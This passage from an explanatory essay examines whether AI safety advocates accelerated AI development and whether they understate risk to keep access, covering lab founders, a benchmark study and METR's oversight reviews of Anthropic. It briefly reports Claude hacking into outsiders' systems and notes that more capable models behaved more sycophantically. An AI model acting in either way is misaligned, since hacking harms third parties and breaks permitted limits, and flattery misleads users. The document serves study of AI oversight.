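Critics in the safety movement say the grant kept OpenAI going after Musk left in 2018, and made the lab respectable among researchers who had distrusted it. A defence of the grant, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, replies that Altman did not need the deal and had invited Open Philanthropy to join in. The dates support the defence on one point, because OpenAI was founded in 2015, two years before the grant. The grant was about a fifth of what OpenAI raised as a nonprofit. But Musk was telling the company that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget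 it", and the grant's $10 million a year was small next to the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019. The grant's effect on OpenAI's reputation is much harder to measure.

Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and some colleagues asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them created Anthropic, which they presented as the more careful alternative. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led a second round of $580 million. Most of that money came from his company, which received non-voting shares in return. Amazon and Google later invested billions.

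Ilya Sutskever directed much of the scaling work at OpenAI and then helped lead its team on controlling superintelligence. In June 2024, he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush it. They also said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Marc Andreessen's firm was among the early investors, so investors evidently did not have to fear AI to back the company.

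### Whether both camps want the same machine

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Salon essay, thinks many of the people who feared AGI and then set out to build it did so because they believed someone eventually would and considered themselves the best people to do it. Torres compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain.

In a 2024 paper, Torres and Timnit Gebru argue more broadly that doomers and accelerationists both descend from a group of futurist movements they call the "TESCREAL bundle", and that both want to build a godlike machine that will bring about utopia. The name combines the initials of these movements, which include transhumanism, whose followers hope to transform human beings through technology, and effective altruism.

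Yudkowsky's early career fits this account well. In 2001 he started a mailing list, SL4, whose stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself. Legg contributed to it. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker, lists perfect health and immortality among Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity. Altman has written that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when almost nobody took the subject seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had been complaining about the race, but Metz and colleagues confirm that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind raise money.

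Still, people who all want superintelligence can disagree about whether it is safe to build it now. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop all work on the most powerful systems, and such a law is unlikely to help anyone who secretly wants to build them soon. The argument also doesn't fit Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who spent their careers in university computer science and came to the warnings late. It does help explain the founders. Unlike someone who only fears AGI, someone who expects it to cure death has a reason to work on it, even when fear gives them a reason to stop.

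### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the case against Anthropic's founders

The most detailed version of the charge comes from critics within the safety movement, who argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" since their years at OpenAI. These critics rely heavily on *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

By Hao's account, the work began as a safety project. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was teaching a simulated AI agent to do backflips by having people judge its attempts. Amodei wanted to try the same method on something closer to human values, and language seemed promising. The OpenAI researcher Alec Radford had already built a small language model, GPT-1, but it was too weak to hold a discussion. So Amodei and Radford trained larger ones, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Along the way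 another of Amodei's teams worked out "scaling laws", which predict how a model's performance improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters.

Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, when researchers still considered a model trained on a few dozen chips large. He wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3. Some colleagues doubted that it would work, and others thought smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and OpenAI's leaders backed him. He argued that because larger models were dangerous, OpenAI should build them quickly and then hold them back, using its lead to make them safe.

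His team then published its methods. Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others, including most of Anthropic's future founders, published the scaling laws in January 2020. The GPT-3 paper followed that year and described a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any comparable earlier model. Critics see this as the behaviour of capabilities researchers, people whose work makes AI more able, because anyone who wanted competitors to go slowly would not have published these methods. OpenAI also soon began selling access to GPT-3, in June 2020, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

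Scaling also brought in money for more scaling. Hao reports that Bill Gates was the last person at Microsoft who still had doubts about investing in OpenAI, and that robots and video games did not impress him. In April 2019 a few researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and more or less answer questions. The demonstration persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

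The critics are right that Amodei's part in this was central and that safety was among his reasons, though Radford, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted bigger models for reasons of their own. "Moderate accelerationist" is a fair description of what these researchers did between 2017 and 2020.

Their record after they left OpenAI is more mixed. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it. Explaining the decision in March 2023, it said it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. The next month the press obtained a pitch to investors in which Anthropic promised to build a model ten times more capable than any then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. In July 2023 it became the first company to offer a model that could read about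 75,000 words at once, and in October 2024 the first to release an agent that could operate a computer by itself. The critics concede that Anthropic was less reckless than OpenAI and that none of these releases was a major advance on the state of the art. But Anthropic still puts pressure on its rivals by competing for customers with every release, even if it withholds its capabilities research.

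### Was it coming anyway?

The oldest defence of all this, which Altman made in a 2015 email, is that nobody could have stopped it. Evidence from the years after GPT-3 counts surprisingly strongly against this argument. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind every GPT model, and was far richer than OpenAI. After GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but by Hao's account Google's leaders did not act until ChatGPT frightened them more than two years later. Researchers at Meta asked for resources to build large language models but could not interest their managers. Chinese companies treated GPT-3 as a curiosity to add to their existing research. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion to develop the technology without clearly explaining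 what it would be good for.

So for more than two years, rivals that had access to the method and could afford to use it mostly chose not to. This supports the charge that safety advocates sped up the race. Since these companies were so slow to copy an existing example, it is hard to believe they would have scaled language models just as fast without one.

DeepMind is a partial exception, because GPT-3 led it to put more resources into language models. But Geoffrey Irving, the researcher pressing for this, had come from OpenAI's safety group in 2019 with a memo on the benefits of scaling. DeepMind's shift is therefore poor evidence that others would have scaled up language models independently.

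The critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But the evidence that Google and Meta were slow in 2021 does not show how slow they would have been in 2025, when computing power was cheaper and a small team could have done what once took a supercomputer. The same evidence also suggests that Amodei's group shares the blame with OpenAI. ChatGPT set off the race, and OpenAI released it after the group had left, while Anthropic was holding back its own model. The group had done much to make such a product possible, and was wrong to expect others to show the same restraint with it.

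Some researchers at OpenAI argued that going faster early was safer. If scientists hold back while chips keep improving, they build up a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power. Using it could then make AI far more capable very quickly, leaving no time to adapt. Looking back, Christiano thought this effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the good from the extra safety research that slower AI progress five years earlier would have allowed.

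The overhang argument is weaker because the supply of chips depends on demand. When AI developers buy more chips, manufacturers have a reason to make more, and Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI as well as lending it existing ones. Early scaling therefore used up some of the overhang and helped pay for the next one. Altman, who had publicly endorsed the overhang argument, later tried to raise money in the United Arab Emirates for new chip factories, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of having too many chips.

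### A careful lab at the front

The other main defence accepts that AI might have come more slowly but argues that who builds it matters more than how soon it arrives. Scott Alexander considers this in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists saw themselves as one "fossil fuel community". Exxon would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He writes that AI safety works like this, and that readers keep asking him why its supporters don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

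Alexander answers that a campaign of shame would hurt the companies most likely to respond to it, which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their staff grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, so he asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. The delay would give safety researchers four more years, but Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible and might not use their results. Alexander says the dates are made up, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might matter more than which company got there first.

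Alexander also thought safety advocates would lose a good deal by declaring war on the labs, which paid for safety teams and gave them the newest models to study. Ordinary AI researchers, who were neutral or friendly towards safety work, might come to see its supporters as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. These are respectable reasons, but someone trying to protect his access would also give them. The fossil-fuel comparison is also rather worse for the movement than he intends, because environmentalists did not start the oil companies, whereas he admits that the best AI labs "got started by AI safety proponents".

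Defenders also predict that a careful lab will set standards that others follow, and some evidence supports this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach set levels of danger. The British government then asked leading companies to describe their own policies before an international summit that autumn, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published theirs. A campaign group probably couldn't have moved them so quickly.

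But a company can also rewrite the standards it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the level below it. In May 2025 it released a model under its third level of safeguards without having publicly defined the fourth, and a spokesperson said the earlier policy was outdated. Some safety researchers had objected from the start that the term "responsible scaling" assumes scaling can be responsible, and that established industries such as aviation already had stricter methods. A careful lab's influence on its rivals is not very useful if the standard they copy is weak.

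A lab at the front of the race may also make warnings about superintelligence more credible, because lawmakers can dismiss a philosopher more easily than the people building it. The 2023 extinction statement became famous partly because three lab chiefs signed it. But that same spring, neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded would sign a letter calling for a six-month pause, even though he had helped found the institute behind it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn complained to Semafor of "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and publicly avoiding any step that would address the concern.

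### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He tried to limit the harm by arguing that Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher he trusted, should join the board. He thought Anthropic was the most careful lab he had seen and could have released Claude much earlier than it did. But he had concluded that "Plan A failed", that companies could no longer keep AI under control, and that governments should cap the computing power used to train new models.

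He has nonetheless continued to defend the investment. Replying to critics of Anthropic in 2025, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and wrote that Moskovitz did much the same. He gave three reasons. First, prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out. Second, greater wealth lets him give more away. Third, AI shares are worth most when AI is progressing fastest, which is also when the world most needs his donations.

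The first reason matters most. If Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, Tallinn did not speed it up, and only took shares that would otherwise have gone to someone less interested in safety. He suspects the founders wanted investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to play a large part. But a venture capitalist who missed Anthropic could back another AI company, so even an investment that fully replaced someone else's may add a little to total AI funding.

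Tallinn acknowledged other weaknesses in his defence. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he conceded that he may not be able to turn his into grants in time if superintelligence arrives very soon. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, declined to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said the same worry had given him pause, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around the time he invested. It is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused. This is a modest defence, but the evidence probably doesn't support a much stronger one.

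### When a careful entrant does harm

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that without a careful new lab, AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Now a careful lab enters. It has a 0.4 probability of being in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and if it leads, the risk is only 10 per cent. But its entry makes the race more intense, so that if a rival leads instead, the risk is 25 per cent. The total is then

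0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 25% = 4% + 15% = 19%

and entry has made the world slightly safer. If the more intense race raises the risk under rivals to 28 per cent, the total becomes

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 28% = 4% + 16.8% = 20.8%

and entry has done harm. The break-even point is about 26.7 per cent.

Almost everyone in the safety movement agrees that a careful lab in the lead would be better than a careless one. They mainly disagree about how much the careful lab's presence hurries its rivals, and therefore how much risk those rivals pose. Nobody can measure the difference between a 25 and a 28 per cent risk, so sensible people can look at the same history and honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether to found a lab.

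The 10 per cent estimate is also open to doubt. A lab that is racing may cut corners itself, and with rivals at 25 per cent, the benefit disappears once the careful lab's own risk reaches 12.5 per cent. DeepMind's founders thought that their understanding of the danger made them the right people to build AGI. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI. Each new group counted itself as the careful lab and its predecessors among the riskier rivals. Anyone founding another lab on this reasoning should ask why outsiders would trust her estimate of its risk if she doesn't trust the estimates existing labs make of their own.

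Tallinn's decision to invest requires a different calculation. If Anthropic would have existed without him, the total is 19 per cent or 20.8 per cent whether he invests or not, and his investment affects only the good he can do as a shareholder and donor. He could therefore have been right to invest even if Amodei was wrong to found the company.

### Does safety research itself make AI more capable?

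Some critics say that safety researchers can speed up AI without starting companies, because much of what they call safety work simply produces better products. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this claim by checking whether standard safety tests measure anything other than general ability. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, so the criticism came from within the safety camp.

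The researchers collected scores for 26 chat models on a dozen or so ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as a measure of each model's general ability. They then ranked the models by ability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

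For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40 per cent as low. The table gives some of their results.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
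| Hard science questions, used to practise supervising AI that knows more than its supervisor | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups of people alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

A company could therefore have improved its results on the first four tests by training a larger model, and announced this as progress on safety. The bottom two tests showed a different pattern. More capable models tended to know moral rules better but not to behave better, and they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers could not reliably guess in advance which tests measured something distinct from ability, and should check each one.

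The figures describe an older generation of models, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral. The study also supports the charge less directly than its title suggests. It shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, but not that safety researchers made the models more capable. Showing that would require tracing a particular technique from their work into the products.

Critics cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as one such technique. Christiano, Amodei and others published an influential version in June 2017. People compare pairs of an AI system's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system trains to score well on those predictions. It worked on Atari games and simulated robots with people judging less than 1 per cent of what the system did, which made human oversight practical for serious systems. Developers later used the same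 method to turn raw language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions, and the critics say this made GPT models fit to sell.

Christiano has replied that holding the method back would have created another kind of overhang. People would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been slower for a while and then more abrupt when they found out. Defenders also value the method as a foundation for more ambitious ways of supervising AI. The critics answer that any company would have had to make its chatbot polite and obedient, because customers and regulators would have insisted. But if any company would have developed the technique anyway, Christiano and his colleagues deserve little blame for making chatbots profitable, as well as little credit for making them safer.

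The stronger evidence against safety research is that it next led Amodei's team to help build a language model, because he needed one good enough to discuss human values with people and none existed. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 when it said that its capabilities work produces the models its alignment researchers study. Researchers who think they can learn how to make powerful models safe only by studying the most powerful ones will always have a reason to want the next model.

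## What safety advocates left unsaid: do they understate risk to keep access?

A researcher who needs a company's newest model for her work also needs the company's goodwill, so she has a reason to be careful about what she says. Critics accuse safety advocates of understating the risk to keep their access. But there are three kinds of access, and each would give advocates a reason to stay silent about something different.

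A safety researcher at a lab has a salary, shares, and computing power for experiments that few universities could afford. If her chief executive has signed a statement about extinction risk from AI, she can probably talk about that risk too. She has more reason to keep quiet if she thinks her own company's safeguards are weak or that it should not be building superintelligence at all. Non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promise not to criticise the company, can keep her quiet after she leaves.

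Outside evaluators test an AI company's models and check its safety claims. They need access to unreleased models and internal data, and a company that dislikes their findings can decline to invite them back. This gives them a reason to soften their findings about that company, though not about AI in general.

Policy organisations want officials to listen to them. They can criticise OpenAI as harshly as they like, but a minister's staff may stop returning their calls if they talk about the end of humanity. This gives them an incentive to leave out a risk that lab researchers can discuss freely.

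### Lying by leaving things out

The best-known version of the charge came from inside the movement. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who founded the London AI safety company Conjecture, accused their fellow advocates of misleading the public about what they wanted. When the two talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on AGI, they kept hearing that a halt would be wonderful but won't happen. By this reasoning, an advocate who asks for a halt will look extreme, and officials will take her less seriously when she later asks for something achievable. So she asks only for the achievable thing, while taking care never to say anything false.

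Leahy and Alfour argued that a politician who hears safety experts recommend responsible scaling policies, but never hears them say that progress should stop, will assume the experts know an acceptable way to carry on. They considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably gives someone else a false one, whatever the speaker intended. The silence also hurt the people who did speak up. Leahy and Alfour had often heard that they were a minority even among safety advocates, and every advocate who hid the same belief made stopping look like a more extreme position than it was.

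Leahy and Alfour believed that many advocates privately thought AI progress should already have stopped, and that otherwise there was more than a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying. They called Paul Christiano's silence the "loudest silence". His Alignment Research Center (ARC) had presented responsible scaling as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour described the practice as lying for personal gain because the silent advocates gained influence.

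Christiano replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and so would probably require clearer evidence of danger.

That month, a truck circled Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 50 per cent chance of doom overall. The truck belonged to Control AI, a campaign against responsible scaling whose website at first named nobody and later named a director who also worked at Conjecture. It is hard to argue that Christiano was hiding his fears when his opponents could show a video of him stating them. He could still have been hiding an opinion about policy, but nobody in the thread produced evidence that he privately wanted an immediate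 stop.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people the post attacked, thought it misstated their beliefs. He said many of them doubted that a pause in training larger models would help much, since chips and algorithms would keep improving meanwhile. An effective pause would have to shut down most chip production, which would be extremely hard to arrange. Greenblatt roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35 per cent, and he thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5 per cent. Someone with those estimates who campaigns for regulation is asking for roughly what he thinks will work. Greenblatt did agree with the critics that people and organisations should say clearly how large they think the risk is and what policy would be ideal.

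Asking for a second-best policy isn't dishonest unless the advocate denies preferring a stronger one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour (signing as "Gabe") also posted the essay, a reader compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it might pass.

Eli Tyre, who had recently talked to a number of people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants, agreed with almost all of the essay but distinguished omission from lying. He said many of these people made statements they believed but left out others that sounded strange enough to hurt their credibility. He would call it lying if someone who was asked directly about AI takeover implied a lower risk than they admitted in private. He guessed that many would do this if asked, but conceded that he had no specific evidence.

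Joe Collman agreed with much of the post but objected to the phrase "personal gain". He argued that if the first step on the path most likely to save the world happens to earn him a million dollars, it doesn't follow that he took it for the money. Another commenter answered that influence is still a personal gain when someone means to use it for good, because it serves their own idea of the good. Collman is right about what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether someone is acting for personal gain or to do good. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, made this point in a survey of safety experts quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He said it was difficult to know how far to trust people's stated motives when these tend to produce the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

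### What Jason Matheny told the Senate

In the same thread, the commenter habryka soon raised a case that tested Tyre's definition. At a 2023 Senate committee hearing, Gary Peters of Michigan asked three witnesses about the gravest dangers of AI. One was Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. Paraphrasing the video, habryka reported that Peters had asked how concerned people should be about catastrophic risks and that Matheny had answered that he didn't know. That looked like a lie by Tyre's definition, though habryka raised the example partly to suggest that the definition was too strict.

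Arthur Conmy watched the video and disagreed. He said Peters had trailed off and finished by asking how fast the technology was moving and when the more challenging issues might arise. Matheny had replied that it was hard to know whether AGI was nearer or farther away than people thought. Conmy took this reply as uncertainty about timing, not about danger.

Ben Pace thought the context counted against Matheny. Peters had used the word "apocalyptic", and the first two witnesses had both taken it up and more or less said there was no need to think about that possibility. Anyone who disagreed had an obvious chance to say so. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question, which was "hiding" rather than lying. Conmy then mostly changed his mind and agreed that Matheny seemed to have chosen not to discuss the risk. Tyre could not decide whether to call it a lie. He drafted an answer he would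 have liked to hear, which said that such forecasts are very difficult but that the fears are credible and more than science fiction.

This depends on what Matheny privately believed. Tyre said only what he would have expected Matheny to think, and nobody in the exchange quoted a private remark that contradicted the public one. If Matheny really didn't know, he gave the senator an honest answer. If he was privately alarmed, he left out something important, but the exchange doesn't show why. He may have wanted to keep his standing with the committee, or he may have disliked giving opinions he couldn't support with data.

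### Policy organisations

Tyre's main example of an omission was more ordinary. An advocate tells officials that they should regulate the most powerful AI systems because someone could use one to design a biological weapon. She believes this, but she also believes stranger things about where AI is heading and doesn't mention them. Another commenter said such omissions were very common among the policy people he knew. Just before the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, he had heard one of the most senior of them say that the letter was stupid and would make later policy work much harder. Any such damage was hard to see, since two months later the heads of three frontier labs signed the statement on extinction, and that autumn the British government held a summit on AI safety.

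In 2026, the head of one European think tank made the same complaint. He wrote that almost every think tank whose staff talked freely with him about extinction obscured the message in public. His own had removed the page about risks from its website, a decision he later regretted. He warned readers to discount his view because his organisation does this kind of advocacy.

He also described a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no risks, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. His think tank hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own version, which named the risks. This is better evidence for the charge than the Matheny exchange, because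 the same organisations held one position in private and published another to keep an official's attention. But the account comes from one man, who thought the drafters had made a defensible bet.

He also said that fewer than 1 per cent of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI discussed human extinction or anything comparable. This is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because most of the organisations that wrote to the UN may never have believed in the danger.

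Some of the movement's discretion had little to do with access. Transformer explains that safety advocates worked behind closed doors for years partly because they feared publicity would start a race to superintelligence. They had reason to, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are famously blunt and had few relationships with labs to protect, for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes a mass movement. He thinks the advocates' best asset is their credibility as experts, and that a popular campaign could lose sight of extinction risk altogether while trying to please everyone else.

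### Speaking from inside a lab

In 2025 a public appeal asked safety researchers at the labs to say openly that they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. Several employees did. One who worked on capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. This person often said such things inside the company and found that it did them little harm, but did not expect the same at other labs. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause and thought it very unlikely that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. At least some lab employees are therefore silent because they disagree with the appeal.

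A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to join in, and his reasons come closer to confirming the charge than anything critics have produced. He didn't think a ban was politically possible, or clearly the best policy. But he also expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence, because senior managers might come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. He thought nobody would be fired for one frank remark, but an employee who embarrassed the company in an interview would stop getting permission to give them. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it is released. He advised listeners to assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind. He regretted that some people might draw wrong conclusions from his own interviews, but thought the good he could do inside the company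 outweighed that.

Soares replied that this was a bad bargain. He argued that if researchers can discuss their work publicly only as long as they never call the race insane, they help the company look responsible and lead officials to think they are less worried than they are. A former OpenAI researcher added that he had been afraid to speak publicly while he worked there, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed or left. In hindsight, he often couldn't name anything concrete he had been right to fear. If his experience is typical, fear can keep a lab's employees quiet even if the lab never punishes anyone for speaking.

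Anthropic's Evan Hubinger is the main counterexample. In the 2023 thread he agreed that people should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic, but not that they should all call for a pause. He compared the situation to climate change. He thought scientists had helped there by saying the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse an end to economic growth had done harm. He nevertheless said that if he had a magic button to stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, he would press it.

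In September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Hubinger backed him and kept his own job. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The second statement is stronger evidence of candour, because lab employees have the most reason to stay silent about their own company's failings. Anthropic was also weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Many people read his post as either a disastrous gaffe or a calculated attempt to sell Anthropic's products through fear, but on either reading he had not understated the risk.

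In 2023, Leahy and Alfour accused Christiano of keeping quiet to gain influence. Three years later he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, which gave him better access than most advocates will ever have, and he was still talking about the danger. That same week he wrote that if companies built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

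The cases of two prominent people don't show what less senior staff can say. Anthropic could hardly have dismissed Hubinger that month without making the story much worse, but a junior researcher would not have had that protection. Coxon's post had also drawn more than 110 million views by then, so it would have been awkward for someone in Hubinger's position to stay silent.

### An evaluator inside Anthropic

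Outside evaluators are the clearest test of the charge, because they have to publish judgements about the company that decides what they may see. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of the evaluation team at Christiano's ARC. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. Critics also attack METR's funding, but the question here is whether its need for access has softened what it publishes.

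In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators such as METR access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered the title's question with "No." METR had few staff, and Anthropic could take back any authority METR had over it. METR had disclosed that some of its people had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with some lab staff. Gyges pointed out that an auditor who had lived with or dated the people whose accounts she was checking would normally have to withdraw.

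METR's next review came out under terms that would worry an auditor, because Anthropic could cut anything from it or veto it altogether. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made the central claim that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version. Their best guess was that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic cut nothing from the review. After the company commented, METR made minor changes, mostly to wording,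 and changed none of its conclusions.

An organisation that was trading candour for access would not have written that. This one may still have held back other criticism because it knew about the veto, and outsiders could not tell. As a partial remedy, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that March, it published its assessments of both the first draft and the revised one, with an appendix on how they differed. It did the same with another review in May. Readers can therefore check whether a judgement softened after the company responded.

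Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published that October, set out the new arrangement. Anthropic said it could not make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company would have no veto over METR's risk analyses. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has other partners and could survive without Anthropic, but nobody can study Anthropic's internal research without the company's data, so some dependence is unavoidable in that work.

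The first large product of this arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, a process that could become too fast for anyone to control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

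The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied the findings to what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that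 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was a good example of what Leahy and Alfour had complained about in 2023, a literally true statement that leaves the listener less worried than the speaker's full view would. This time, however, an outsider had read the private version and was free to describe it.

Anthropic sounded too reassuring at another time that year. After incidents in which Claude hacked into outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic later retreated from this letter, and that Amodei accepted the company could have handled the matter better.

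METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The lighter review in October, which was subject to a full veto, had needed no redactions. A company will want to keep more evidence private when an evaluator sees more, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how much criticism the company has suppressed.

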